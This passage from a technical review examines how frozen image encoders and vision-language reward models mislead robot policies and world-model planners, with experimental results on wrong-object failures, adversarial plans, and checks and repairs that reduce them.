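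With predictions five steps long, the score was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the encoder, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters did not extend the reliable range. Predicting all the way to the target extended it to at least 20 steps with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2.

Longer predictions also helped the robot finish tasks. When the planner aimed at an image of the finished task and replanned after every step, extending the prediction from 5 steps to 30 raised success from 30% to 52%. That took six times as much computation. With computation held equal, the rate was 47%.

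Alrasheed and colleagues tested the planner without the encoder or the predictor. They let it try its five-step sequences in the real simulator and scored them by the true distances of the hand and the objects from the target. Success was 92% when the target was 5 steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps. Some failures on distant goals therefore come from scoring plans by closeness when they are too short to reach the target, not from how an encoder arranges its images.

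Detours only partly explain why a wrong outcome can lie close to the goal. Along the expert demonstrations, the embedding distance to the target fell almost steadily. But when the target was far beyond the end of the plan, good and bad sequences ended at similar distances from it, so distance gave the planner little basis for choosing between them.

A longer horizon gives the search more to cover. With four possible moves per step, there are 16 two-step sequences but 1,024 five-step ones. Prediction errors also accumulate over the extra steps. Even with 30-step predictions and constant replanning, the planner in Meta-World failed in nearly half the episodes.

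A longer horizon doesn't correct the ranking of final outcomes either. In the drawer example, it gives the robot more time to reach a state that exactly matches the goal photograph. If the search doesn't find that state, the outcome with the wrong drawer is still 0.1 from the goal, while the outcome with the right drawer and the arm withdrawn is 1.0 away.

### The way back can take longer than the way there

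The objection in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, that straight-line distance is the same in both directions, holds however the coordinates are rescaled.

Suppose a robot can push a ball from the centre of a table into a deep bin in one action, but its gripper can't reach into the bin, so it can't get the ball back. If the embedding puts "ball at the centre" and "ball in the bin" at distance 1, that distance is right when the bin is the goal. But when the centre is the goal, a ball in the bin looks closer than a ball in a far corner, three pushes away. A planner that can't reach the centre within its horizon would choose the bin and ruin the task. A distance of 100 would avoid this, but the bin would then look far away when it is the goal.

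Sommer and Schilling define the time to a goal as the smallest number of actions that reaches it, or infinity if no actions do. This time is a quasimetric, meaning that it obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only at the goal, but need not be symmetric. When it isn't symmetric, no norm of the difference between two embeddings can match it for every pair of states.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the length of the shortest path from any state to any goal is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the shortest path lengths in some environment. Their method learns a quasimetric by pushing states as far apart as possible while keeping the learned distance across each recorded step no greater than the step's actual length. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several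 chains until the shortest chain is taut, when the distance between the objects equals that chain's length.

One experiment tested how much asymmetry matters by training the same objective with a symmetric distance. It used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The symmetric version did as well as the asymmetric one when the only goal was to reach the top (96.1 against 95.9), but worse when the car had to reach nine different states (73.3 against 85.6).

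The pattern makes sense because a robot with one fixed goal needs distances in only one direction, so symmetry does little harm. Symmetry becomes a problem when one space has to serve goals at both ends of the same route, which is how developers intend general-purpose encoders to be used. But these models received the car's position and speed instead of images, so the size of the gap is not evidence about VIP or DINOv2.

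Symmetry did little harm in the VIP paper, perhaps because the robots opened doors, turned knobs and folded a towel, all of which a robot can undo. Cutting, pouring and gluing would be a harder test.

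## What does a policy learn when it is trained on a frozen score?

When a planner exploits an error in its score, it makes one bad plan and then starts again. A policy is trained to repeat whatever scored well, so it can learn to exploit the error repeatedly. Training may also make such errors easier to find, because it searches through thousands of episodes, and planning with R3M's distances often got worse with a larger search.

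In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on several frozen scores and used the simulator's record of object positions to measure what the robots actually did. One score was the similarity LIV computes between a camera image and a sentence.

### Training on LIV's similarity to a sentence

In the simulated task, a robot arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The reward was the cosine similarity between LIV's embeddings of the last camera image and of the instruction. A trial counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot stacked the decoy and not the red cube.

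The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement, so different noise leads to different movements. Luo and colleagues froze this policy and trained only a small selector, which uses the first image to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences. They trained the selector four times, twice each with PPO and GRPO (standard reinforcement-learning algorithms), and evaluated each run in 64 trials with a blue decoy. For comparison, they trained the same selector on the simulator's own signal that the task was complete. The table shows totals across the four runs.

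| Outcome in 256 trials | Before training | Trained on LIV | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube stacked | 81 | 16 | 226 |
| Blue decoy stacked instead | 72 | 177 | 17 |
| Neither stacked | 103 | 63 | 13 |
| Mean LIV similarity | −0.170 | −0.163 | −0.177 |

Training on LIV made the robot stack more often, but 177 of its 193 stacks used the wrong cube, compared with 72 of 153 before training. A score that didn't distinguish between the cubes would have left that split roughly even. LIV's scores were apparently higher for the blue cube, although the instruction specified the red one.

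The last column shows that the selector could learn the task and that doing the task properly lowered LIV's score in all four runs. The policy with 226 successes would have earned less LIV reward than the untrained one with 81, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. The differences in similarity are small, but they still affected training because the code rescaled the rewards by their spread.

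Luo and colleagues also multiplied LIV's score by the output of a success classifier they had trained on simulator labels. This gave 224 successes, compared with 225 for the classifier alone, so LIV's score added nothing.

The failure depended on the scene. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, none of the same four selectors stacked the decoy reliably more often than before. In a second task, opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, LIV training didn't reliably increase wrong-object failures in any of six runs, but it didn't teach the task either. In four of those runs, the similarity rose by about 0.022, three times as much as in stacking, while the number of successes in 256 trials fell by 8.

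The stacking result is limited because it comes from simulation and the selector could only choose among movements that the frozen policy already made. Those movements included stacking the decoy because half of the policy's 48 training demonstrations showed it. The goal was also given as a sentence. Distance to a photograph of the red cube on the block might have ranked the two cubes correctly, but Luo and colleagues did not test that.

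### Earlier warnings about similarity rewards

Similarity rewards had misled agents before. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in two games and a grid world, rewarding them based on the cosine similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour. They first fine-tuned the encoders, CLIP and a video version of it, on recordings of expert play. The agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations.

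The similarity score between a recording and its instruction stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed the recording, negated the instruction or swapped the order of two subtasks. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and neglected the harder actions that required good timing.

In one set of experiments, rewarding failures by mistake reduced the final score more than failing to reward successes. The proposed explanation is that a missing reward removes some guidance but leaves the game's own reward intact, while a false reward makes a situation look closer to the goal than it is, and the agent later has to go back for the step it skipped.

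*FuRL* (2024) used pretrained LIV as a reward in online reinforcement learning, called this reward "fuzzy", and added a training step to align the score with the task.

### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain their results with a formula for a policy that has to stay close to its starting point. Let τ be one execution, meaning everything the robot does in one trial, and let r(τ) be its score. If π₀ is the initial policy, training looks for the policy π that maximises

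mean score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term uses the same measure of difference between distributions as VIP's derivation. A large β heavily penalises any departure from π₀, so it corresponds to weak optimisation.

To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each probability π(τ) to zero. With a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, this gives

r(τ) − β · [ log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

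and therefore

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the mean of e^(r/β) over the initial policy's executions. Each execution keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its score.

Now group the executions by outcome. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of an outcome c becomes approximately

new share of c ≈ old share of c · [ 1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all) / β ]

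So under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common when its mean score is above the mean over all executions. If training only shifts probability between that outcome and some of the others, the same formula applies within that smaller group.

In the drawer task, for example, the robot has to open the middle drawer, and a wrong-object failure is opening the upper one instead. The score comes from Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge robot videos. It uses eight frames of the trial to estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded. In 512 trials, the initial policy produced the following results.

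| Outcome | Share of trials | Mean Robometer score | Share predicted with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 19.9% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | about 0.18 | 63.9% |
| All | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

For the wrong drawer, the formula gives 14.1 × (1 + 0.29/2), or about 16.1. Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but both outcomes score far above the average, which the many fruitless attempts pull down. Training therefore turns fruitless attempts into both successes and wrong-object failures. Someone who watched only the success rate would see it rise and conclude that the reward was working.

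The formula doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it applies to distance rewards too. In the two-drawer embedding from the previous section, the total VIP reward was 0.905 for opening the wrong drawer, 0.005 for opening the right one and withdrawing the arm, and 1.005 for matching the goal photograph exactly. Suppose the initial policy does these in 10%, 8% and 2% of trials and otherwise does nothing, which earns zero. The mean reward is then 0.111 over all trials, 0.205 over successful ones and 0.905 over those that open the wrong drawer. Training therefore makes both success and opening the wrong drawer more frequent, but the wrong drawer increases much faster.

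Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the means. Suppose successes always score 0.65, while half of the wrong-object failures score 0.9 and half score 0.3. The failures' mean is 0.6, so with β = 1 the successes come out slightly ahead. With β = 0.05, an execution that scores 0.9 gets e^5 (about 148) times as much weight as a success. If the two outcomes were equally common before training, wrong-object failures end up about 74 times as common as successes.

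Luo and colleagues saw this when they trained the selector on Robometer's score for the drawer task. In two GRPO runs with 128 evaluation trials in total, successes fell from 22 to 8 and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107.

### Reward models built for the job

Unlike LIV, Robometer was built to detect whether a robot had finished a task. So was RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model, which grades robot videos from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues kept both models frozen and trained all 252 million parameters of the network that refines the noise, which is much more of the policy than was trained in the LIV experiment. Each run took 5,040 episodes in simulation.

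Some of the trained policies were then tested on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. The robot figures come from 120 trials per row. All figures are percentages.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Robot: success | Robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
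| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

On the robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the policies from all three Robometer runs made this mistake more often than those from any completion run. The two groups' success rates were too close to tell apart.

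Robometer had looked accurate before training. If you pick one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's simulated trials, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure is a wrong-object failure, it scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because only 17% of the failures were of this kind, and against the others Robometer scored the success higher 91% of the time (0.17 × 54 + 0.83 × 91 ≈ 85).

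Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction and rescored the same videos. With "pick up the cup", the mean scores for opening either drawer fell below 0.02, so Robometer's scores do depend on the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the top drawer. The scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

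A policy can exploit a more general frozen model even more completely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to detect whether a robot had succeeded. In a nut-assembly task, a policy trained only on this success signal collected more and more reward but never completed the task. In a can-placing task, Qwen3-VL detected success in 26.1% of demonstration clips that stopped before the task was finished.

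### A check before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's executions, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that can flag a bad reward before training starts:

1. Run the initial policy on a fixed set of test scenes.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward under consideration.
4. Flag the reward if the mean score of the wrong-object failures is higher than that of the executions they compete with.

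The check took between 120 and 512 executions, while a single training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can supply them by watching the videos. On videos of the initial policy on the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have flagged it there too.

The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full network, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The most convincing test used the stacking task with a near-red decoy. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, the check predicted more wrong-object stacks, and training raised them from 20% to 69% of trials. When the researchers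 swapped the cubes, the check predicted no increase, and training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

In the swapped case, the check would have raised a false alarm if it had compared stacks of the decoy with all executions, because those stacks averaged 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34. The right comparison was with stacks of the target, which averaged 0.73, because this policy stacks one cube in place of the other. Users therefore have to work out which outcomes their policy substitutes for each other, and they can't do that from the score alone.

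The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the average increase over eight training runs was 10.2 points. One reason is that reweighting covers only behaviour the initial policy already shows, while full training can create new behaviour. If the initial policy never opens the wrong drawer, there are no scores for that failure to compare, so the check would miss it if the robot learned it later.

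One research group produced both tasks and all nine studies, which tested Robometer and RoboReward-8B. To apply the check to VIP or DINOv2, one would replace the score in step 3 with the distance reward. The calculation would be the same, but this work did not test how accurate it is for those encoders.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the damage. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated trial, they restored the recorded scene, returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, and rendered the frames again. The new frames showed the robot pulling at the upper drawer without opening it.

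This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. After training on the new score, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 16% of simulated trials and succeeded in 31%, about the same as with true completion. On the real robot, it opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, while policies trained on the original score did so in 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement with the 69% failure rate, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

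Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't fix the problem, so the second rendering didn't cause the improvement. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm was far too strict. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful trials, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 trials.

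The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. It also corrects only one kind of error. If an encoder rewards the arm for matching the pose in a goal photograph, moving the other objects back doesn't change the arm's pose, so the reward stays too high.

### Policies trained on distance to a goal image

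Tests of policies trained on VIP or DINO goal-image distance are fewer and less detailed. The clearest failure is the real-robot cloth task described earlier, where one policy learned to move an empty gripper across the cloth after practicing with VIP's reward.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used VIP's goal-image reward as a baseline on ten simulated manipulation tasks. Its own reward, which predicts how far apart in time two frames are, beat every baseline, including VIP, on nine of the ten tasks in both success rate and speed of learning. But it combined the learned rewards with a true signal of task success, which rewards only real completions and so counteracts false goals. The comparison therefore can't show what a policy would learn from VIP's distance alone.

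*RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) compared scores on one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth. It counted a point each time a model's estimate of progress reached a new high. With VIP, the failed attempt collected 82% as many points as the successful one. This is a single pair of videos, and the count makes VIP look worse than its own reward would, because it leaves out the reward that VIP subtracts when the robot moves away from the goal.

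Yang and colleagues also trained policies directly on similarity to a reference video, measured by a comparison network built on DINOv3 with small trained additions. On nine simulated tasks, this worked less well than rewarding only confident progress along the reference. However, their similarity score is a trained comparison of short clips rather than plain distance between DINO features.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot training, provides the closest test of plain DINO distance. It trains policies with PPO inside DINO-WM, which uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The reward depends on the distance between predicted and goal embeddings, with a bonus for getting within a set distance of the goal. The text also describes a bonus for getting closer than before, but the printed formula takes a minimum where that would need a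 maximum, so that term only penalises moving farther away. Training worked in the single-wall environment, but Push-T "remains a challenge". Because the policy learned from predicted embeddings, the difficulty with Push-T could come from the world model as well as from the distance.

A reward based on frozen DINO features can track success closely when it measures how the features change rather than their distance to a goal. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how frozen DINOv3 features change over half a second of successful behaviour, then rewarded the robot for producing a change of similar direction and size. In simulation, policies trained on this reward came close to full success at closing a drawer and closing a microwave, while those trained on Robo-Dopamine, a frozen reward model that estimates progress, solved neither task. On the microwave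 task, the 20% of checkpoints with the highest reward had an average success rate of 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with the DINOv3-based reward.

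## Can a planner find actions that reach the goal only in the model's prediction?

A planner that uses a world model can exploit more kinds of error than a policy rewarded on real images, because it measures distance to the goal from a predicted embedding. Even if the frozen encoder ranked every real image correctly, the search could still choose action sequences whose outcomes the predictor gets wrong.

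Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, describe the problem with one equation:

predicted distance = real distance + prediction error

Suppose 300 action sequences would all end at distance 10 from the goal, and the prediction errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted distance will be about 7.1, or about 6.2 with 9,000 sequences. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest prediction, but the robot still ends at distance 10. For N sequences and errors with standard deviation σ, the predicted distance of the chosen sequence is too low by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average.

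That bound assumes a fixed set of candidates. CEM samples its later rounds around the actions that scored best in earlier ones, so it can concentrate on actions whose predicted outcomes are closer to the goal than their real outcomes.

Gradient-based search can also lower the predicted distance to a goal without lowering the real distance. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot and a frozen world model called H-JEPA, which uses its own encoders rather than DINO. Ten steps of adjusting the actions reduced the real distance to the current target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. Predicted distances still helped compare action sequences taken from recordings, where their correlation with real distances was 0.41. Among plans produced by the long search,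 the correlation was −0.03.

### Telling a bad prediction from a bad distance

Researchers can find out what went wrong by executing a plan, encoding the final image and comparing its distance to the goal with the distance the model predicted.

| Predicted distance | Distance of the real final image | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The prediction was right. If the task still failed, the distance is at fault. |
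| Low | High | The predictor is at fault, because the actions did not produce the predicted ending. |
| High | Low | The predictor is at fault. It made a promising plan look bad, and a planner would normally reject it. |
| High | High | The prediction was right, but the planner found nothing better. The search may have been too small or too short, or the distance may have led it the wrong way. |

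The last case needs another test, because the planner may have missed a good action sequence or tried one and scored it badly. Jia and colleagues used the planner's predicted distance to score action sequences they knew would work. If the known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. If it scores worse, more search is unlikely to help.

In this test on DINO-WM models with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the known solution scored better than every candidate in 29 of 34 failures on Push-T, and better than all the final candidates in 19 of 25 on Wall. The search was therefore the main problem on these tasks. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned world model with perfect predictions, kept the same limited search, and found that planning barely improved, which supports the idea that search can fail on its own.

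Manipulation tasks in Metaworld gave the opposite result. In all 67 failures, at least one candidate scored at least as well as the known solution. Jia and colleagues then measured distances to the goal from the real final images. In a random pair of one successful and one failed plan, the successful one was closer 94% of the time by this distance, but only 54% of the time by the predicted distance. The encoder's distance therefore worked well on these plans, but the predictor lost the information needed to tell success from failure.

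With DINO-WM, a search four times as large raised the number of Push-T successes from 62 to 70 out of 96, but in Metaworld successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The larger Metaworld search still lowered the predicted distance on 108 of the 112 tasks.

Jia and colleagues also degraded the Push-T predictor by storing its parameters with fewer bits, leaving the encoder and the distance unchanged. The share of failures in which the known solution ranked below another candidate rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits. This is direct evidence that prediction errors alone can cause a planner to misrank a solution that it would otherwise have failed to find.

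Their test is less useful for finding faults in the distance itself, because the goal image usually came from executing the known solution. That solution's real distance was then zero, so a wrong outcome could score better only if the model's predictions were wrong. Comparing several imperfect outcomes is a better test of the distance.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how well world models rank the outcomes of action sequences using predicted outcomes and using real images. It tests five models on 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting points per task. Two of the models, DINO-WM and PreJEPA, use frozen DINOv2 features. On Push-T, all five ranked the outcomes better with real images, so the predictor caused at least part of the ranking error. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, distances between real images were also uninformative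 for all five, which suggests that the distance measure is a problem.

Either of two differences between the studies could explain why the Push-T result seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's finding that real images hardly improved DINO-WM's ranking of its final candidates. Zhang and Li's candidates came from DINO-WM's own search, which makes them harder for its distance to rank, while Min and colleagues used candidates from LeWorldModel's search. Zhang and Li also required the pusher to end in the right place, while Min and colleagues judged only the block's final pose.

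### How a longer search can lose a good plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not when executed. A plan that does reach the goal when executed is genuine. The name "adversarial plan" comes from work on image classifiers. As an example from that work, the paper shows a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

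One experiment tested whether search finds actions that reach the goal only in the model's prediction. The researchers executed the plan after every round of search, always from the same starting state. They tested two planners, CEM and MPPI, with three released world models: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel, and JEPA-WM, which comes from Terver and colleagues' study. All but LeWorldModel use a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

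With DINO-WM on the Wall task, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling, but the distance from the real final image to the goal rose. Since both distances use the same frozen encoder, the growing gap between them must come from the predictor.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of the problems it solved after at least one round that its final plan failed to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven had rates from 14% to 68%, and the other six had rates of at most 8%.

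The adversarial rate reflects more than steady decline. On Wall, CEM solved 82% of the problems after at least one round but never more than 56% after any single round, so many plans must have switched between success and failure. Some of the 64 losses may be plans that happened to fail in the last round. Still, Tian and colleagues could compare the earlier successful plan with the final failing one for 61 lost problems on Wall and 21 on the cube task, and in every case the model predicted a smaller distance for the failing plan.

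Adversarial plans, which reach the goal only in the model's prediction, are hard to detect before they are run. Given one adversarial and one genuine plan on Wall, the predicted distance to the goal identifies the adversarial one 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The predicted final embeddings also resemble those of real training images, so checking for unusual embeddings doesn't help. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on the cube task, where the planner could combine ordinary actions into a sequence the model mispredicted.

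Faulty data caused much of the trouble on Wall. In the training images, an action of size 1 moves the agent two units, but the recorded position changes by only one. The model therefore underestimated how much actions change the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

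All four high rates with frozen DINOv2 came from Wall, and Zhang and Li describe the same mismatch in the Wall data released with JEPA-WM. On Push-T and in the maze, the rates with frozen DINOv2 were between 0% and 6%. The high rates on other tasks came from LeWorldModel, whose encoder was not frozen during training. The Metaworld tests did not track plans from round to round, but they are better evidence that prediction errors mislead planning with frozen DINOv2 on tasks without this mismatch.

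### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair tests whether a plan's actions agree with the movements the model predicts. Each model step covers a block of five actions, and the check works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the embedding after each block.
2. A small extra network looks at two successive predicted embeddings and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It has learned to do this from real images and recorded actions.
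3. The check squares the difference between that estimate and the sum the plan asks for, then averages over the blocks. This gives a mismatch r.
4. The planner adds r to the predicted distance, with a weight, and ranks the candidates by the total.

For example, the movements to the right in one block of a plan may add up to 5, while the predicted embeddings look like those that a total of 2 would normally connect. The mismatch for that block is (5 − 2)² = 9.

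The total for a candidate is

C = predicted distance + β · (σ_d / σ_r) · r

σ_d and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted distance and the mismatch across the candidates in that round. Their ratio puts the two terms on a similar scale. β sets the strength of the check, and Tian and colleagues chose it using about 50 separate problems for each task.

Suppose a genuine plan has a predicted distance of 3 and a mismatch of 1, and an adversarial plan has a predicted distance of 2 and a mismatch of 5. Without the check, the planner chooses the adversarial plan because its predicted distance is lower. If the mismatch is added with a total weight of 0.5, the genuine plan scores 3.5 and the adversarial one 4.5, so the planner chooses the genuine plan.

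The network estimates the sum of the actions because their order often doesn't affect the final state. For example, moves of 1, 2 and 3 units end in the same place as moves of 3, 2 and 1. In the Two-Room task, the network predicted the sum almost perfectly but predicted individual actions no better than always guessing their average.

The table shows the percentage of successes without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average plan, while the success columns are for the sampled plan that the planner normally executes.

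| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47 | 37 | 41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14 | 71 | 75 |
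| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | CEM | 7 | 77 | 81 |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6 | 67 | 52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| DINO-WM | Maze | CEM | 0 | 100 | 92 |

The check helped most where the search had been losing good plans. It needs no retraining of the world model and added only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time in the two settings Tian and colleagues timed. But it produced no significant gain in any of the last six rows, and the success rate fell in five of them. The adversarial rate is therefore worth measuring before adding the check. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real arm, testing 30 rounds on 50 problems would require 1,500 executions, with the starting scene restored before each one.

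The check also cannot correct errors in the encoder's distance to the goal, because it only compares the planned actions with the predicted movement. If the model correctly predicts that the robot will open the wrong drawer, the mismatch is low, even if the encoder places that outcome close to the goal.

### Successful candidates that rank too low

Even when the search finds a sequence that would work, the planner may choose another. Zhang and Li's data show how often this happens across 144 episodes per task, each with 64 final candidates from a small search.

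In the maze with JEPA-WM, at least one candidate would have succeeded in 130 episodes, but the top-ranked candidate succeeded in only 81. In the other 49, about a third of the total, the planner found a working sequence but ranked a failing one above it. The difference in predicted distance was sometimes small. In one episode, the top-ranked sequence had a predicted distance of 0.614 and missed the goal, while a sequence at 0.627 reached it. DINO-WM did about the same, with its top-ranked candidate succeeding in 82 of the 128 episodes that had a working one. As with DINO-WM, most of JEPA-WM's ranking error in the maze came from its predictor.

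On Push-T, DINO-WM's small search found a successful candidate in 34 episodes, and the top-ranked candidate succeeded in 24 of them. Perfect ranking would have added only ten successes, so finding good action sequences mattered more than ranking them. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' diagnosis of Push-T.

The larger search that the developers normally use did not remove the misranking in the maze. With JEPA-WM, at least one final candidate succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, but the top-ranked candidate succeeded in only 75.7%. A final candidate chosen at random did just as well (76.9%), as on Push-T.

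### Why replanning hides some mistakes

Open-loop success is the success rate when the robot executes a whole plan without looking again. Closed-loop success is the rate with replanning.

Suppose the goal is to move a block 10 cm. The model predicts that a push of size 10 will do this, but the block moves only 8 cm. An open-loop plan stops there, 2 cm short. If the planner instead replans from a new image, it chooses a push of size 2, which moves the block another 1.6 cm. A third push leaves the block less than 1 mm from the goal. The model's relative error is the same for every push, but the absolute error shrinks because each push covers a shorter distance.

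Zhang and Li measured both kinds of success for DINO-WM. The larger search scored 9,000 sequences per plan, and the smaller one scored 320. All figures are percentages of 144 episodes.

| Task | Small search, open loop | Small search, closed loop | Large search, open loop | Large search, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56.9 | 82.6 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Push-T | 16.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
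| Wall | 16.0 | 31.9 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

In the maze, closed-loop success was similar with both searches, although the larger one produced much better single plans. Measuring only closed-loop success would miss most of that difference, so Zhang and Li recommend also reporting open-loop success and how well the planner ranks candidates whose outcomes are known.

Replanning gives the planner both new images and more searches, so their effects need to be measured separately. On Push-T, Zhang and Li gave JEPA-WM's single open-loop plan as many candidates as six small closed-loop searches combined. The single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52, so the new images brought no measurable benefit. The new images did help in the maze, where replanning with 1,920 candidates succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a single plan with 9,000.

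The setup of a closed-loop test can also hide adversarial plans. On Wall, DINO-WM's standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans start to get worse, and lets the robot plan again. Tian and colleagues measured 88% success after two plans, and the round-trip check raised it only to 89%. On LeWorldModel's cube task, however, the check raised closed-loop success from 70% to 81%.

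Replanning from a new image cannot fix every mistake. The robot may already have knocked an object out of reach. If the model keeps predicting that the same move will pass through a wall, the planner may choose it again. Replanning is also of limited use when the plan is too short to reach the goal. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues with frozen V-JEPA 2.1 and five-step predictions, replanning raised success on distant goals only from 23% to 30%.

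### Does better one-step prediction help?

Developers often choose between versions of a world model by its error in predicting the next embedding. This error helps identify very poor models. DINO-WM, for instance, improved greatly on Push-T when Zhou and colleagues gave its predictor more training data. But among reasonably accurate models, a smaller error doesn't reliably mean better planning.

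Cheung and He (2026) tested this with LeWorldModel in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained a released model for five more epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its prediction error and closed-loop success after each one. To express the error in physical terms, they trained a decoder to estimate object positions and other state variables from embeddings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted embeddings.

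On Push-T, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by another 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across 15 versions of the model from these five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. The high overall success rate doesn't fully explain the plateau, because in parts of the workspace with little training data, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first epoch and ended at 87.5%.

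In Two-Room, further training cut the one-step error by 93%. Planning success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 3.1.

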